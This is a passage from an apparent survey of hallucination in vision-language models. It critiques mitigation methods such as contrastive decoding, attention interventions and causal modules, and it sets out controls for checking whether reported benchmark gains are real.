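To separate the objects, Hu and colleagues store an average vector for each class in a table $D$ and add a second term to the projector's output:

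$$\text{new output} = \text{projector}(f) + \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f\,(D W_k)^{\top}}{\sqrt{\sigma}}\right) D W_v W_o$$

Here $f$ is the encoder's vector for an image patch, $\sigma$ is the vector size, and $W_k$, $W_v$ and $W_o$ are learned matrices. The second term is a weighted mixture of object averages. A similar module in the last layer of the language model uses a table of visual averages and a table of textual averages.

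Hu and colleagues derive this from back-door adjustment, which requires the same weights for every case. But their weights come from the softmax and depend on the current image patch, so a patch showing a table may retrieve the average for chairs more strongly than the average for toasters. This keeps the link between image and context that the adjustment is meant to break. The module may still learn to separate the objects, but the causal formula does not guarantee it.

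For LLaVA-1.5 (7B), the improvements were small. CHAIR_S fell from 52.1% to 51.4%, recall rose from 79.4% to 79.9%, and its MME score rose from 1,508.5 to 1,522.1. The first LLaVA gained more. Its 13-billion-parameter version improved from 711.2 to 872.1 on MME, and its CHAIR_S fell from 30.3% to 28.2%. But the modified versions of this model also used a different batch size and learning rate in the first training stage, which may account for some of the gain.

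The POPE results are evidence against the proposed mechanism. If the module weakens links between objects that often appear together, it should help most on the adversarial split, which asks about absent objects that commonly accompany those in the image. But all three models improved least on that split. For LLaVA-1.5, the score rose by 0.84 points on the random split, 0.52 on the popular split and 0.34 on the adversarial split. Testing a module of the same size filled with random vectors would show whether the object averages contribute anything.

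### Why the kind of error matters

The accounts conflict less once we separate the tasks. In an attribute question, the right answer has a place in the picture, so we can probe for it there. The two studies of attributes measured different stages, which helps explain why they seem to disagree about materials. Veikherman and colleagues searched the image tokens and found evidence for the right material in most errors. Zhang, Zhan and Wang measured the final answer and report that the visual signal points the wrong way, but with a classifier at layer 28, they also found information that the answer did not reflect. Both results fit a model that encodes much of the evidence about a material and then loses or misreads it.

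In a knowledge conflict, the model has learned an answer that differs from what the image shows. The wording of the question affects which answer the model gives, and it sometimes wrongly follows its memory and sometimes wrongly follows the image. An intervention that increases the image's influence could help when the user asks about the color of a blue banana in the picture, but hurt when the user asks what color bananas usually are.

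Questions that require facts about an object add another stage at which a model can fail, which is recalling the fact. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) first check whether a model can identify what the picture shows. One model mistook Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, for the Forbidden City and so placed it in Beijing. In another case, the model recognized a moth but gave the wrong native region. When a model recognizes the object but answers wrongly, Vo and colleagues repeat the question with the object's name in it. If the model now answers correctly, it knew the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. They found errors both before and after recognition in all four models, but they caution that their categories do not establish the cause of each error.

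Object hallucination differs from all of these because the correct answer is that the object is absent. No patch shows that an image has no microwave, so a test has to look for image tokens that wrongly support "microwave" instead of evidence the model failed to use. The detector by Wang, Yang and colleagues comes close to such a test. For about 80% of hallucinated objects, none of the three most attended image tokens decoded to the object. This suggests that most of these errors do not start with a patch that the model encodes as the wrong object, although the logit lens can miss such an encoding.

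Combining this search with an erasure test would separate the accounts better than either alone. If the pale patch decodes to "microwave" and masking it removes the word, the error probably started in the encoding. If the stove decodes only to "stove" but masking it removes "microwave", the error probably arose in how the language model used an accurate encoding. If no mask changes the word's probability when the rest of the caption is held fixed, the immediate cause is probably the text, even if the picture influenced the earlier words.

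## What the cuts cost, and when they help

Researchers usually judge a remedy by whether the model hallucinates less afterward. But a hallucination score can also fall because the model writes shorter captions, names fewer objects or answers "no" more often, even if it uses the image no better. A method can also look better than it is because its baseline is unnecessarily random.

### Fewer errors by saying less

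Suppose each photograph shows ten objects and a model names ten objects in each caption. Errors tend to come late in a caption, so assume that 5% of the first five objects named are false, and 35% of the next five. An average caption then has eight real objects and two false ones, for a CHAIR_I of 20% and a recall of 80%.

If the model now stops after five objects, CHAIR_I falls to 5% and, assuming the errors are independent, CHAIR_S falls from 91% to 23%. But recall also falls, from 80% to 48%, and the F1 score for objects drops from 80% to 63%. The model is no more reliable about each object than before, and the CHAIR scores improve only because it leaves out the second half of its list.

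In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared two ordinary ways of choosing words with InternVL3.5 (8B): beam search, and nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the most likely candidates. On 500 COCO images, beam search had a much lower CHAIR_S (30.0% against 43.2%), but its captions covered only 37.2% of the real objects, compared with 66.9%, and a slightly larger share of the objects they named were false (18.0% against 16.1%). Much of the improvement from the 32-head adapter in an earlier section also came from making captions half as long.

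Scores on yes/no questions have a similar weakness when a model becomes more likely to answer "no". In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) therefore recommends reporting the share of yes answers on POPE, and reporting caption length and supported content alongside CHAIR.

### Why contrastive decoding raised POPE scores

VCD subtracts the scores from a run with a noisy picture, assuming that the model hallucinates more in that run. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* found that on yes/no questions, the model mostly answers "no" when the picture is noisy. On the random COCO split of POPE, LLaVA-1.5 (7B) answered "yes" to 39.2% of questions with the clear picture and 28.2% with the noisy one. Subtracting the noisy run's scores therefore pushes the answer toward "yes".

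Whether this push helps depends on how often the model answered "yes" before. The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions. On the random COCO split, VCD raised the share of yes answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial split of GQA, another image collection, VCD raised the share from 54.0%, which was already too high, to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

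The researchers then tried two dummy methods that don't address hallucination. The first adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and the second answers "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. On the random COCO split, the first reached 87.6% and the second reached 89.6%, which was better than VCD.

These tests used greedy decoding. With random sampling, VCD also benefits from its rule of discarding any word less than a tenth as likely as the top word. When only two answers are possible, this rule removes the less likely answer whenever the other has a probability above 10/11, or about 91%. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 gave "no" a probability of 91.2% when asked about a cell phone that was not in the picture. Ordinary sampling would answer wrongly 8.8% of the time, but with the rule the model would always answer correctly.

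On GQA, the rule alone raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 1.3 points on the popular split and 1.2 on the adversarial split, while full VCD raised it by 1.4 and 1.3. On the random split, the rule gained 1.6 points and VCD gained 2.8, so the rule accounts for only a little over half of VCD's gain there.

The same question applies to other methods that researchers compared with direct sampling. On the adversarial COCO split, LLaVA-1.5 reached 83.6% accuracy with greedy decoding in these experiments. CausalMM (83.70%) and the masking method VEGD (81.43%) improved on sampling baselines of 76% to 79%, but neither clearly beat greedy decoding. FCCT's 85.17% would be a gain of about 1.6 points over greedy decoding, compared with 6.2 over sampling. These comparisons are rough because the experiments had different setups.

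### The same critique for captions

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the critique to captions and newer models. They also tested SID, whose impaired run keeps only the image tokens that seem least important. The table shows CHAIR_S in percent for 500 COCO images.

| | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | InternVL3 (8B) |
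|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the one-tenth rule only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

VCD already includes the one-tenth rule but did worse than the rule alone in all three models, so the subtraction seems to have undone part of the rule's benefit. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtraction with random noise of a similar size, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S was 51.4%, which was also better than with VCD.

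They don't report recall, so greedy decoding may have scored better partly by naming fewer objects. But it also scored best on LLaVA-Bench, which rates whole answers, so naming fewer objects is unlikely to be the full explanation.

Bendre and colleagues also examined LLaVA-1.5's internal layers as it answered POPE questions. From layer 8, a simple classifier could detect whether the object was in the picture, but VCD's correction hardly reflected this information. It moved 96.5% of the false "yes" answers further toward "yes". The average shift in the margin between "yes" and "no" was 3.32 for false answers and 3.60 for correct ones.

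Adding one constant to the margin of every question gave higher accuracy than any of the three contrastive methods tested. The best constant reached 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.0% for VCD. This constant was positive, so it could not correct a false "yes", and the whole gain came from present objects that the model had missed.

SID's average shift was 1.61 for false "yes" answers and 3.11 for correct ones. Combining it with a constant shift toward "no" might therefore remove more false answers than correct ones, which would count in favor of contrastive decoding. However, the model may have been less confident in the false answers to begin with. SID's shift would then add no information beyond the model's original confidence, and a stricter threshold for "yes" would work just as well.

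### Where an edit can still change the answer

A correction also has to act at a depth where it can still affect the output. In *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested six models by deleting the visual contribution to the model's internal vectors at each layer in turn and letting the remaining layers run. They rescaled every deletion to the same root mean square (the square root of the average squared coordinate) so that no layer would seem important only because its edit was larger.

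They measured the change in the output probabilities from $p$ to $p'$ with the KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes:

$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{p'(w)}$$

In every model, the effect peaked, then fell and stayed low. The "evidence anchoring boundary" is the first layer after the peak where the mean effect over three neighboring layers is below 10% of the peak, and so is the 75th percentile of the effects in all remaining layers. Zhou and colleagues set the boundary with 48 questions per model and tested it on 72 others.

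| Model | Boundary | Effect before the boundary, relative to after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Layer 12 of 32 | 13.9 times |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | Layer 13 of 40 | 13.8 times |
| LLaVA-NeXT (34B) | Layer 33 of 60 | 26.1 times |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | Layer 16 of 28 | 17.5 times |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32B) | Layer 40 of 64 | 18.2 times |
| InternVL3.5 (8B) | Layer 18 of 36 | 25.0 times |

These ratios make late edits look weaker than they are, because the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. If an early edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 88% to 50% and a late edit lowers it to 80%, the ratio is already about 14.

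When Zhou and colleagues decoded the answer from each layer, it often became more reliable after the boundary, where this edit had lost most of its influence. The answer was still forming in those layers, so an already fixed answer doesn't seem to explain why late edits fail.

The change may be less sharp than the term "boundary" suggests, because a smooth decline would also satisfy the 10% rule and Zhou and colleagues did not report results for other cutoffs. The boundary also applies only to this kind of deletion and to yes/no questions, where the question tokens may already contain the information the model needs. As an earlier section described, blocking the image damages captions much more than yes/no answers, so captions may have a later boundary. The result therefore doesn't rule out methods that strengthen attention in the last layers.

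### When subtraction corrects an answer and when it damages one

Zhou and colleagues next tested when subtracting a counterfactual improves an answer. The counterfactual run replaces the image tokens' vectors with an average. If $M$ is the normal margin between "yes" and "no" for a claim, and $M_{\text{cf}}$ the margin in the counterfactual run, the corrected score is $G = M - M_{\text{cf}}$. For two competing claims, such as "the bus is yellow" and "the bus is red", the differences between their scores follow the same rule:

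$$\Delta G = \Delta M - \Delta M_{\text{cf}}$$

The table shows invented scores for a yellow bus. A positive difference means that the model prefers "yellow".

| | Normal run | Counterfactual run | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction corrects the answer | −0.10 | −0.25 | +0.15 |
| Subtraction damages the answer | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Subtraction changes nothing | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

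Subtraction therefore helps when the counterfactual run scores the wrong claim higher and hurts when it scores the right claim higher. At its usual strength, VCD is less likely than $G$ to reverse a correct choice because it adds this difference to the normal score instead of replacing it. It reverses a correct choice only if the right claim's lead in the counterfactual run is more than twice its lead in the normal run.

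On AMBER's attribute questions, subtraction raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 (7B) by 13.4 points on the 521 pairs where the counterfactual run favored the wrong claim. Arithmetically, subtraction cannot lower accuracy in this group or raise it on the other pairs. Over all 2,378 pairs, accuracy fell by 0.4 points. These figures imply that subtraction corrected about 70 pairs and made about 80 others wrong. For the 13-billion-parameter version, it corrected about 39 and made about 156 wrong.

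On questions about whether two things touch, accuracy fell 5.3 points in the smaller model and 16.0 in the larger one, but this test had only 94 pairs. Subtraction had little effect on questions about spatial position because the counterfactual run rarely favored either claim.

For objects, the team tested whether $G$ could separate correct "yes" answers from false ones with the same original confidence, which is the comparison needed to defend SID. On the adversarial split of POPE, $G$ ranked a random pair of one correct and one false answer correctly only 51% to 53% of the time, close to guessing. SID might do better because it uses a different impaired run, but it would have to pass the same test.

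Zhou and colleagues then built a router that keeps the original answer unless calibration data support a correction for that type of question. For questions about attributes, it can subtract all, part or none of the counterfactual score. They chose its settings on one set of images and tested it on others. The router raised accuracy by 1.6 to 1.8 points in three models, whereas subtracting the score on every question lowered it by 0.3 to 4.9 points.

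A second correction adds the difference between the final logits and those decoded from an intermediate layer. It would have looked much more useful if it had been tested only on POPE's adversarial split. With settings calibrated for that split, it raised accuracy there by 3.3 to 7.1 points. The same settings changed accuracy on the random split by −0.3 to +0.8 points and lowered scores on TextVQA, which asks about text in images, in three of four models.

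### Acting only when the risk is high

HALMES, the method of Hu and colleagues, checks at each word whether to use contrastive decoding. It measures how much attention each head gives to the image, along with attention to the prompt and to the caption so far, the balance between text and image, and how widely the attention spreads. A small network turns these measurements from the most recent words into a risk score. Contrastive decoding starts when the score stays above a high threshold for several words and stops when it stays below a lower one, so brief fluctuations don't switch it on and off.

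The researchers trained the network on captions of 5,000 COCO images, using the words that came before each real or hallucinated object. It reached an AUROC of 91.3% for Qwen3-VL (8B) and 90.5% for InternVL3.5 (8B).

Some of that accuracy may come from position. Hu and colleagues removed real objects that came after the first hallucination in a caption, so the remaining real objects appear earlier on average. Several of their measurements also change with caption length. For example, the average attention per earlier word tends to fall as the caption grows because there are more words to attend to.

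In practice, HALMES switched contrastive decoding on for about 70% of words. To check whether using it less often would help on its own, the team also switched it on for a random 70% of words, and for seven words in every ten. The table shows averages over five contrastive methods on 100 COCO images.

| Contrastive decoding used | CHAIR_S | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 37.0% | 38.8% |
| Always | 36.4% | 40.7% |
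| For a random 70% of words | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| For seven words in every ten | 36.5% | 41.0% |
| When HALMES detects risk | 32.4% | 44.8% |

The timing therefore matters, and HALMES's better score did not come from naming fewer real objects. A further control could switch on contrastive decoding after a fixed number of words. If that worked equally well, a word counter could replace the attention measurements.

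The benefit over ordinary decoding depends on the model. On 500 COCO images, Qwen3-VL's CHAIR_S was 33.6% with nucleus sampling, and four of the five contrastive decoding methods raised it when always applied. With HALMES, it was between 29.0% and 31.8%, but plain beam search reached 30.8% with similar coverage. For InternVL3.5, HALMES lowered CHAIR_S from 43.2% with nucleus sampling to between 35.6% and 38.4% without reducing coverage, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

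HALMES prevented about 60% of the cases in which constant contrastive decoding had made an answer worse, but it also harmed some answers that constant contrastive decoding had improved. HALMES skipped the correction for 30% of words but still ran slightly slower than constant contrastive decoding.

### Acting only on uncertain words

*See Only When Needed* by Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describes CAI, a method that needs no trained detector. CAI changes attention only in deep layers and only when the model seems uncertain about the next word. To measure this uncertainty at each deep layer, CAI decodes the previous layer's vector with the output layer and computes the entropy of the resulting probabilities, then changes attention if the entropy is above a threshold.

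In one test on LLaVA-1.5, CAI worked best when it started at layer 27 of 32 and used an entropy threshold of 0.1. This threshold is low enough that, with two possible words and entropy measured in natural logarithms, CAI acts whenever the model gives the likelier word a probability below about 98%.

CAI then raises the attention score $a$ of each image token according to how similar the token is to the current text token at the bottom of the language model:

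$$a_{\text{new}} = a + |a|\,w, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, so $w$ lies between 0.27 and 0.73. An unrelated image token with $s = 0$ still gets a $w$ of 0.5, and one with $s = 0.2$ gets 0.55. If both tokens' scores start at 2, they become 3.0 and 3.1. So, according to its formula, CAI applies only under certain conditions, but when it does, it raises attention to much of the image.

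An uncertainty threshold also misses confident errors. In one example from Lei and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5's output included a nonexistent plane, but entropy was low in many layers, so CAI did not intervene. A threshold could also miss an error caused by a strong association between stoves and microwaves.

Lei and colleagues measured performance and speed on LLaVA-1.5. The POPE figures are averages over the benchmark's A-OKVQA questions. The full version of CAI also subtracts the predictions of a run without the image.

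| Method | Time per token | POPE accuracy | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 74.8% | 56.6% |
| CAI, attention only | 1.03 | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| ONLY | 1.30 | 78.6% | 48.4% |
| CAI with contrastive decoding | 1.47 | 83.7% | 39.6% |
| VCD | 2.40 | 75.9% | 59.6% |

For captions, CHAIR_S fell by 17 points. Changing attention accounts for 13 of those and adds only 3% to the time per token, but Lei and colleagues don't report recall or caption length. On POPE, contrastive decoding accounts for 6.5 of the 8.9 points gained, so the critique of weak baselines applies to most of that improvement. On the adversarial COCO split, full CAI raised accuracy from 75.87% to 82.77%, which is still slightly below the 83.6% that *The Mirage of Performance Gains* reports for greedy decoding.

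The choice of settings may also have inflated some of the reported gains. Lei and colleagues searched for the best layer, threshold and contrast strength, and the search they show used the random A-OKVQA split, which is also one of their test sets. Gains on the other test sets are less affected if the settings stayed the same.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

VCD runs the model twice for every word, and Lei and colleagues found that it took 2.4 times as long as ordinary decoding. Extra computation can also improve results in other ways, so a fair comparison would give beam search or a second check of the answer the same amount of time.

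A selective method saves computation only if it can decide before starting the second run. The router by Zhou and colleagues decides from the counterfactual scores, so it scores each claim twice even when it keeps the original answer. EAZY takes about 2.6 times as long as writing a single caption. Greedy decoding needs no extra run and no search for settings.

The preparation these methods require is easy to overlook. HALMES needs training data from each model, and methods that select heads may need thousands of test runs before use. Huang therefore recommends reporting the resources needed for calibration separately from those needed for use, and comparing methods at matched speed or coverage where possible.

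### Controls that rule out other explanations

Each of these other explanations for a better score requires its own control. The table combines Huang's recommendations with controls from the experiments in this and earlier sections.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Any change of this size would help | Change the same number of random heads, mask a region of equal area, or add an equally large random vector |
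| The model says less | Report recall or coverage, and compare captions of equal length |
| The model leans toward "yes" or "no" | Report errors on present and absent objects separately, and add a constant to every margin |
| The words are less random | Compare with greedy decoding, and apply the one-tenth rule alone |
| The settings fit one benchmark | Choose them on other images, then freeze them and test on another benchmark |
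| The method uses more computation | Compare methods that take the same time |

The first control has to match the intervention closely. Random heads should come from the same layers as the chosen heads, because layers differ in influence. An equal-area mask should cover another visible object rather than a blank wall.

Huang also proposes counting corrections and new errors separately. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that a method corrects, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. One method corrects five answers and introduces no new errors, and another corrects 15 and introduces ten. Both raise accuracy to 85%, but the first has a harm rate of 0% and the second 12.5%. For a radiology report, this difference could matter more than overall accuracy.

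### Which models researchers have tested

LLaVA-1.5 remains the most common test model, although it is much older than current models and hallucinates more. In the caption experiments by Bendre and colleagues, its CHAIR_S with greedy decoding was 50.0%, compared with 22.8% for Qwen2.5-VL. A method that improves LLaVA-1.5 by 15 points may therefore not improve newer models as much.

Researchers have also tested several generations of Qwen and InternVL models, but settings rarely carry over from one model to another. When Hu and colleagues trained their detector on either Qwen3-VL or InternVL3.5 and used it on the other, its AUROC fell to between 80% and 86%, and it wrongly flagged about a third of normal segments.

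Newer architectures can also change which attention weights are available to measure. Qwen3.5 (9B) combines ordinary attention with linear attention, which does not compute a separate weight for every pair of tokens. Hu and colleagues trained a new detector for this model and still reached an AUROC of 88.2%. On a subset of COCO images, HALMES lowered CHAIR_S for all five contrastive methods, for example from 28.1% to 26.4% with VCD.

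Most of these tests can't be run on closed models, because users usually receive only text. Huang sorts methods by the access they need. Contrastive decoding needs the logits, and changing attention or internal vectors needs access to the model's activations. Methods that change the input or check a finished answer need only text output. On a closed VLM, researchers can edit the picture, change the question or verify each object mentioned in the answer, but only the company that runs the model can disable its attention heads or block its attention to an object such as a stove.
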